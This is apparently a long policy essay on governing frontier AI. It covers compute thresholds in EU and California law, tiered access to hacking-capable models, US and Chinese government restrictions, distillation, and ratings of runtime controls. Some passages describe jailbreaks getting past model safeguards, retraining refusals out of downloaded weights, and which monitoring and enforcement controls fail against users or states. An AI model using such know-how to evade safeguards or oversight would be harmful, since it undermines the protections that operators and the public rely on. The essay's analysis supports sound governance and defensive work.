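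Leicht expected unequal access to become a political issue even if cheap models were nearly as good, because the idea of a rich elite with private access to the best AI is easy to explain and to resent. This issue could also lead governments to provide AI themselves, which Leicht considered a costly temptation.

### Which of Ord's forecasts have held?

Ord described what would follow if further pre-training brought little improvement, so whether that assumption holds matters most. The February 2025 paper assumed that base models would stay at about GPT-4's level or improve only slowly. The October version raised that level to GPT-5, which suggests that the original was already out of date after eight months.

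Evidence since then points to continued progress. Models keep getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, which OpenAI's researchers linked to better pre-training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, 4.5 times Ord's rough figure for a GPT-4-level model. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for pre-training, so it may well have grown more slowly than before 2024, but it evidently hasn't stalled.

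Ord has since argued that inference will remain expensive because reinforcement learning is an inefficient alternative. In OpenAI's charts for o1, about 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI replied that Ord infers a lot from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and that better methods can more than double the return on reinforcement learning.

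Solving the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with o3 cost more than paying people to do it, which matched the forecast that AI might at first be more expensive than people. But a year later GPT-5.2 did slightly better at a small fraction of the cost, so people had only a short time to study the ability before it became affordable.

Ord also expected less need for enormous data centres, but companies have kept building them. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s. The cost of inference hasn't kept the number of AI agents small either. Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that nearly two billion could soon be running, though this is an upper limit and assumes that they use cheap models, so we can't infer from it how many copies of the best models anyone could run.

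Users now pay more for more reasoning, much as Ord described, but open-weight models have not become less important. They are still only months behind the frontier, and Frieder's competition system needed just four modest chips to run one. Ord's October caveat about people who need only a few tasks done has so far been a better guide to the risk than his original argument.

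## Do laws based on training compute still catch the most capable models?

Laws based on training compute probably still catch the largest models from the leading companies. They can miss smaller models that become nearly as capable when someone runs them for long enough or builds good software around them. They also only weakly constrain models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

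A government that wants developers to check dangerous models before release needs some way to tell which models those are before anyone has tested them. Training compute suits this purpose because developers plan it in advance and can estimate it with simple arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation for a large language model:

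C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has the 37 billion active parameters of DeepSeek's V3-Base and trains on 45 trillion tokens, as V4.1-Flash did. The formula gives almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

Few developers can afford that much. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 5.6 million hours, costing $11 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour. Ten times as much compute would cost $110 million. A threshold at either level leaves out universities and most start-ups. The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

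### The thresholds and their legal status

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the threshold (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

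The EU threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but can't win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards.

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adopted the same threshold. It requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical incidents, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts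 SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). Catastrophic risk includes contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or causing a billion dollars of damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

None of these thresholds counts the compute that people use to run a model after its release.

### What goes into the total

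The definition of training compute matters more for reasoning models than for earlier ones, because much of their development happens after pre-training. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The state's definition doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate training data.

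Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100 as training compute. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, train a teacher model for distillation, train a reward model, or run safety tests.

Under these rules, teaching a model to reason hardly changes the total. DeepSeek spent 147,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero, R1 and their training data. If the chips ran at half their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the rate that the Commission assumes in its own examples, that comes to

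147,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reasoning accounted for roughly 7% of it.

Someone who adds reasoning to another company's model may take on no new duties. In the EU, a person who significantly changes a model can become responsible for it as its provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Repeating DeepSeek's work on V3-Base would use less than a tenth of that model's original training compute. Distillation uses far less: Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 in seven chip-hours, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

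The rule on discarded samples has more effect on a company that uses each model to train the next. Suppose it generates ten trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, then keeps the best trillion. At two operations per parameter, it has to count 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, before it starts training the new model. Ruiloba Portilla considers this cycle a harder problem for thresholds than long reasoning after release, because the cost of running models is falling fast. The EU's way of counting deals with part of the problem if developers report accurately.

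### Ord's objection

Toby Ord's 2025 paper for Forethought makes the best-known argument against these thresholds. Ord expects a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the EU and California thresholds, to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. His formula counts each tenfold increase in inference compute as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which gives 10^26.8, or about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about six times California's threshold and 63 times the EU's. The coefficient affects the result more than the rounding does, since Ord started from a range of 0.5 to 1, which would give anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

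Matching a model at the EU threshold takes much less extra inference compute. By the same formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, orders of magnitude more inference compute, about 27 times the usual amount. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the longer trace would be about 27,000 tokens. R1 already generated more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest contest problems.

However, models above the threshold can reason at length too, and in Ruiloba Portilla's data they stay ahead at every inference budget. Training compute may therefore still indicate roughly which models are best, even if it no longer indicates what any of them can do. That limitation matters less for the EU, whose definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. It matters more for California,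 whose law is about specific harms, because a model that can help to cause one is dangerous even if a better model exists.

Caparelli Piochi cites R1 as a real example, since it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about a third of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. R1 shows that a threshold can miss a leading model. It is weaker evidence that inference can replace training, because o1 also reasoned at length, so longer reasoning alone can't explain how R1 matched it.

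Caparelli Piochi calls this mismatch between training compute and capability "threshold decoupling" and names two other gaps. One is that developers test models before release at a fixed inference budget, but customers may later use a much larger one. The other is that auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and can't fully rely on it when they can. The poster version of the paper adds that agents make all three gaps worse, and that their total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train them.

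That can happen across millions of tasks, but one task uses very little. Generating 100 million tokens with R1 takes roughly

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

ignoring the extra cost of long contexts. R1's training used about 470,000 times as much. A rule that added inference to the training total would barely register a single serious attack.

### Improvements from outside the model

Long reasoning is only one way to get more out of a model than its developer measured. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also considers tools and other software around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Once people know how to build such software, the method can spread freely, even if the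 model is closed and stays on its owner's servers.

The effect of restricted assets is harder to test. A government might combine a model with its own secret list of software flaws, and the developer can't measure the resulting capabilities without seeing the list. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

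Critics could reply that the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, run on frontier models or something close to them, so the model is still the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models are still necessary, but they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with the right software, even if the highest level still requires a frontier model. Frieder's ARC Prize entry supports this argument because it scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than o3 had, using an open-weight model and four modest chips.

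Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which already has duties as a model developer and would share responsibility with other companies under some of the paper's proposals. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but the paper's examples don't depend on where its authors work.

### How much of the objection survives

Plateaus limit how much extra inference can improve a small model. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that if current trends hold, a given amount of training compute sets an upper limit on what inference can add. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates strict compute thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data come mostly from science and mathematics benchmarks and don't cover repeated attempts with a filter to pick out the good ones. Such filters often exist for tasks like hacking.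 In AISI's simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so plateaus offer least reassurance about hacking, one of the abilities that most worries governments.

Another reply is that companies with strong reasoning models mostly cross the thresholds anyway, which is plausible in the EU. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. A model trained on 45 trillion tokens passes it with more than about 37 billion active parameters. With the same data, a model would need about 370 billion to pass California's threshold, and few companies publish enough information for outsiders to tell which models do.

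Some capable open-weight models stay below both thresholds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the EU threshold, according to the figures Ruiloba Portilla uses, and R1 took less.

European governments have pressed for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the models that Ord is worried about, so no single threshold can fix both problems.

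Another defense of thresholds is that they are only a first filter. *Beyond Training* treats them this way, as a useful means of finding models that need closer attention. But a first filter should err toward catching too many models, because later tests can clear the harmless ones. If it misses a dangerous model, those tests may never happen. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but this helps only if someone notices the model that the threshold missed.

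### Three ways to repair the rules

Each of the main proposals would require someone to measure something new:

| Proposal | Who measures | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold for models trained to reason | The developer | Pre-training compute, and whether later training taught the model to reason at length |
| Tests at several token budgets | The developer or an outside tester | Dangerous abilities as the budget grows |
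| Duties on whoever runs the model | Companies that build products on it, and cloud providers | How much their software adds, and signs of misuse |

Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The lower threshold would catch R1 and gpt-oss-120b but not the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by publishing a base model without reasoning training, which others could then add with a thousand examples.

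MIRI has proposed a much stricter international agreement. According to Ruiloba Portilla's summary, governments would have to approve and oversee training runs above 10²² FLOP, and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. By the estimate above, R1's reasoning training would have exceeded the post-training limit, while s1's used about a ten-thousandth of it. A limit on post-training compute can therefore restrict large-scale reinforcement learning, but it does almost nothing to restrict distillation. Applying the lower threshold to every base model would be simpler, but would mean regulating many more developers.

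Caparelli Piochi wants developers who test at several reasoning budgets to declare the largest budget a customer can set for one call and test for dangerous abilities at that level. Auditors could check the declaration against signed technical specifications and usage logs. But a limit per call is the wrong measure for an agent, because McFadyen and colleagues found that models still improved over many calls when each call was capped at about 16,000 reasoning tokens. Open-weight models have no enforceable maximum, so Caparelli Piochi would have their developers disclose the relevant information in the model's documentation.

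Goemans and colleagues suggest a better starting point, which is to ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A tester might allow $4,000 per attempt, which buys 100 million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. Running 50 tasks ten times each would then cost $2 million. A company that spends over $100 million on training can afford this, but a public institute that has to test dozens of models might not be able to. It could start with small budgets and raise them only for models whose scores are still rising. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after release, as people find better ways to use the model.

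Legal duties on whoever runs a model would cover improvements that its developer never saw. Goemans and colleagues think a company whose coding or security product is much more capable than the underlying model should test that product as model developers test their models. Those companies would be hard to find among the huge number that build on AI. Cloud providers could look for unusual use of compute, but a single attack might not stand out, since one eight-chip server can process 100 million tokens in about seven hours. Ord sees a more basic problem with counting inference towards a threshold, because the law would then have to regulate how people use dangerous objects, whereas present thresholds regulate the objects themselves.

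Tests at realistic budgets seem the most useful of the three because they measure the abilities lawmakers care about. Regulators would still need a rule for deciding which models to test. A low compute threshold would work well if crossing it led only to a cheap first test, and the result determined whether heavier duties applied.

### Models used only inside a company

A developer can use its best model for months before selling it, or never sell it. Staff may also have much larger inference budgets than customers, since they can use the company's own chips. Ord warned that a company might repeatedly use its models to train better ones without anyone outside knowing how capable they had become. In his reading, such training would pass the EU's threshold, but the Act would require oversight only once the company deployed the model.

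Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training begins. The duty to assess risks covers the model's whole life, starting with pre-training. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. The early duties therefore apply to a company that plans to sell its model, but one that never intends to sell can argue that it is exempt.

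Some lawyers may reject that argument. *Beyond Training* cites research concluding that the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. It adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply to running such systems.

California requires a public report only when a developer makes a new frontier model available to others. Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally, but lawmakers removed those assessments from the public disclosure rules, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. State officials can learn about a dangerous internal model before the public does, but only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer judged the risk correctly.

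Ord proposes that companies disclose what their best models can do now and what they plan to build next. Goemans and colleagues discuss rules for the company as a whole, such as an extra review before anyone uses a model with extended reasoning. These rules could apply even if the company never sells the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that this approach can turn into paperwork and, if it involves licences, can favour established companies. It also does little about open-weight models, which anyone can run without belonging to a regulated company.

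## What do today's restrictions on access achieve?

Restrictions on access give defenders a head start, probably of months, in using the most dangerous abilities of new models. They stop many ordinary customers from misusing a hosted model, but do little against a government that runs a model on its own machines. The value of the head start depends on how much people can fix before open-weight models catch up.

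### Who gets the less restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of its hacking ability. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing instead. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and that Anthropic was giving access to about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws.

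Anthropic still sells its top model under two names. The public version is now Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers the less restricted version, Mythos, to vetted security teams and life scientists at the same price. By default, the company keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

The safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary customers' work outside the risky areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

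For hacking, the version of a model reserved for vetted users can complete far more requests than the standard one. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI trains its cyber models to be more skilled and to refuse less, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from skill. If most of it comes from refusals, someone who got around them in the standard model would gain much of what the restricted version offers.

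Security teams have to apply for the less restricted Claude models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
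| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, which attacks its systems to test them, must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The company must also confirm that it runs background checks. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

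OpenAI and Google have similar programmes. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Blue for defensive work and Red for simulated attacks. At first, OpenAI offered its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected Red customers. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on hacking.

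These companies are also competing for customers, and Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. A company therefore has a commercial interest in whom it judges trustworthy enough to buy its most powerful product. Its vetting can still be useful, but that interest is a reason for someone outside the company to check it.

### How the American government became involved

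In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order describes the framework as voluntary. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have required a licence only under an existing law or a new one passed by Congress.

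The administration did use existing export-control law that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department acted on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to separate its customers by nationality. The models returned on 1 July.

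Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had some reason to worry, because Fable's safeguards are the main barrier between the public and Mythos's abilities, so a reliable jailbreak would in effect release Mythos. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted to use it.

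Two weeks later, the government acted before a launch, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved around 20 companies. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, writing that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published 12 days after the limited launch, reports that the administration allowed a wide release after further testing at the Commerce Department's AI centre.

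CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun choosing which companies could use new models early, a decision the developers used to make. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. Both statements could be technically true, because a developer that has seen Anthropic lose two products in a day may do what the government asks even if no law requires it. For roughly this reason, the Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

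The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, although the two sides had reached an agreement in September. Conner points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers.

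There is also doubt about the independence of the testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the body's officials to report informally to a White House office. It is reasonable to keep dangerous test results secret, but keeping the rules secret prevents outsiders from telling whether the government treats companies equally.

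The delays of June and July were short compared with the months-long lag between closed models and open-weight ones. They may have been worthwhile if they gave testers time to find and fix a serious weakness, but they did little by themselves to slow the spread of hacking ability. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

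The framework also leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes policy consultant Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework was never going to suit Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it depends on developers' cooperation. A law aimed at open-weight models would face a separate obstacle in the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate such models.

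### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas. It doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

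The American order in June did almost the reverse by stopping people from using models on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese draft mainly concerns where the technology itself goes. But it exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not affect the Chinese models people have already downloaded.

Future open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. This could matter a lot because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If Beijing refused a licence for a model with dangerous abilities, it could prevent a release that Washington has no power to stop. But it seems more likely to approve nearly everything, since the commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

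### Policy against unauthorised copying

Governments can also try to protect restricted models from adversarial distillation. The White House issued a memo on the subject in April 2026, and the House of Representatives has a bill, H.R. 8283. Other proposals would blacklist companies that copy American models.

A blacklist could hurt a Chinese developer, but probably not by cutting off its supply of Claude conversations, because the companies Anthropic accused had already found ways around its refusal to sell in China. A blacklist would do more damage if it also stopped them from renting foreign data centres. Most of the effect would then come from the loss of computing power, which the government could impose without proving that anyone had copied anything.

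Anthropic and OpenAI's accusations are hard to verify because the companies haven't published the records behind them. Before punishing a firm, the government would need to examine the records itself and let the firm respond. Otherwise a developer could use the blacklist against a rival.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has taken the opposite view and called for American open-weight laboratories to distil from leading models too. The best argument for this is that Chinese developers will probably keep copying leading models regardless of the rules, so a rule that only Americans obey leaves the world dependent on Chinese open models. American developers already learn from those models and could learn directly from Claude or GPT.

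Tan's proposal would probably strengthen American open models, but it would also shorten the time before anyone could download abilities that the leading companies now restrict. OpenAI found that a student model can learn to exploit software flaws even from traces of harmless defensive work, so American laboratories couldn't easily copy the useful skills without the dangerous ones. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether competing with China matters more than delaying dangerous abilities.

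### Why a company can withdraw a service but not a download

The company hosting a model can end a customer's access by canceling the account's permission, which makes the next request fail. It can do this to one customer or to all of them, as Anthropic did in June.

A downloaded model needs no such permission, and every copy still works if the developer deletes the original. A government can ban use of the model, but it then has to find the people who use it. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

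Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this problem, because someone who has the weights can retrain it to comply. *Beyond Training* distinguishes trained refusals from checks outside the model, such as a separate program that screens requests or a limit on how many a customer can send. Retraining the model doesn't remove these outside checks while the company controls the servers, but someone running the model on a private machine can leave them out.

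Withdrawing a hosted model has limits too, since the company can't take back an exploit that the model has already written.

### Which controls would work against whom

*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of controlling AI models while they run. Six of them monitor use, for example by counting tokens or recording which customer sent a request. Seven verify claims about, for example, which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce rules with tools such as output filters, limits on the number of requests, and an off switch.

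For fifteen of the 20, at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. Two more are two or three years away. Another two, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need five to ten years of research. The last is measuring the energy used by each request, which Ansari considers speculative.

A commercial basis doesn't guarantee that a control will stop a determined person. Ansari therefore also rates each one against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who retrains it) at three levels of resources. These are the results for users and for a state that runs the model:

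| Adversary | Controls rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with few resources | 13 |
| User with moderate resources | 6 |
| User with the resources of a state | 3 |
| State that runs the model itself | 0 |

Present controls are therefore best at stopping casual misuse. They work much less well against an intelligence service posing as a customer, which has the money and time to open many false accounts and look for jailbreaks.

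When a state runs its own model, Ansari rates 17 controls inadequate and three partial. Most fail because they depend on the operator to count tokens honestly or keep the filters on. The three partial controls are secure chips that attest which model they run, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and limits on requests.

The partial rating for request limits seems generous. Ansari argues that even a state would need a commercial platform to work at a large scale, but a large Chinese data centre such as Horinger could probably run tens of thousands of 100-million-token tasks a day without one, which is plenty for espionage.

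The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the 20 controls were, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. That check didn't cover the ratings against adversaries. Still, a second rater would probably agree with the zero for a state that runs its own model, because nearly all the controls require the operator's cooperation.

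### How much time does restriction buy?

Supporters of tiered release argue that it gives defenders a head start that lasts until open-weight models catch up or attackers find a way to use the restricted model.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to justify restricting access to it. Calling a product too powerful to sell certainly advertises it, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch with OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI also withheld the model and talked about its risks.

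Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports the sceptics. It reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic was right that the model made attacks easier, but defenders may not have needed Mythos for much of their search for flaws.

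The seven months are not the length of the head start. They mean that closed models in general would have reached this level around November 2026 if progress had followed the trend. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which allows a rough range:

- If open models stay four months behind the best closed model, they match Mythos Preview four months after April 2026, in August.
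- If they stay seven months behind the trend, they match it 7 + 7 = 14 months after April, in June 2027.

The first case assumes that open developers can copy a sudden jump as fast as ordinary progress, perhaps by distillation, and the second assumes that the jump doesn't help them at all. The truth is probably in between. Epoch AI estimated in October that the open model GLM-5.3 was close to the best models of March and April. If the same is true of exploits, much of the head start on Mythos Preview had gone by the autumn.

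Attackers may also have gained access in other ways. After Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, the head start depended on Fable's safeguards as well as on the progress of open models. The jailbreak that Amazon apparently reported came within days of the launch. One jailbreak doesn't give every attacker full use of the model, particularly for an attack that takes thousands of steps, but it suggests that the safeguards alone can't guarantee a head start of several months.

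### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, roughly eight weeks after the project began. That is about 200 per partner, or about 25 per partner each week. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations.

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If a partner finds more than it can fix, then

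unfixed flaws = (found per week − fixed per week) × weeks.

A partner that found 25 serious flaws a week and fixed 15 would have 80 unfixed after eight weeks. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the same flaws. So faster searching helps defenders only if repairs keep up, and the count of 10,000 doesn't show whether they did.

Later programmes put more weight on fixing flaws. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including money for organisations that patch flaws. Anthropic also let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches. In July, the government opened a clearinghouse where companies can share information about flaws and how to fix them. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment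 to cheaper access, training and technical help for people who protect essential services.

The credits would not go far at the highest inference budgets. A 100-million-token search with one of the best models costs about $4,000, so $35 million would pay for

35,000,000 / 4,000 = 8,750 searches.

If each program needs repeated searches, the money covers even fewer. Prices are falling quickly, which will help, but attackers will pay less too.

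Seven months after Glasswing began, many software flaws were still undiscovered. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. A study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. Firefox and Linux are both open source, and experts have inspected their code for years.

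The head start was useful even though each stronger model finds flaws that the previous one missed. Attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws, and a program has a limited number of them. It isn't clear how soon flaws will become scarce, partly because developers keep writing new code. Until they do, defenders will need a new head start with each generation of models.

The other 360 Linux exploits used known flaws. Developers may already have published fixes for many of them, but a fix protects only the machines that have installed it. A model that can quickly turn a known flaw into an attack leaves slow organisations with less time. Defenders benefit from a head start only if

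time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start.

A browser that updates itself can meet this condition within weeks, but a hospital with equipment that no longer gets updates may never meet it, however long the head start.

### The case for resilience

Resilience means reducing the harm attackers can do even with a strong model. For computer systems, this includes installing fixes faster, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and dividing networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything. For biology, it includes screening synthetic DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early.

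The main argument for societal resilience is that it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model. A separate backup works equally well against someone who uses a stolen Claude account, a downloaded Chinese model, or a state's own system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Ansari rates no present control on a running model as adequate against a state that operates the model, which strengthens their case.

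Building resilience takes longer and costs more than restricting access, and many more people have to pay for it. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview on its own in a day, but thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments have to improve their own systems. Some harms are also hard to repair. A fast-spreading disease, for example, is much harder to contain than a software flaw is to patch. Restriction is therefore most useful against dangers that take a long time to build defences for, and only if people build those defences while access is restricted.

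### What restriction costs researchers and smaller countries

Independent security researchers can get only the lowest level of access to the less restricted Claude models. This level covers bug hunting but not developing exploits or offensive tools, which researchers often need to prove that a flaw is serious. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Someone who uses an open-weight model to attack the same software faces none of these rules.

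Anthropic can't vet everyone, and it has reason to ask for more proof from people who want more dangerous help. But independent researchers have found many important flaws, and the current rules make it easier for a large company to protect itself than for an unpaid volunteer to protect widely used software.

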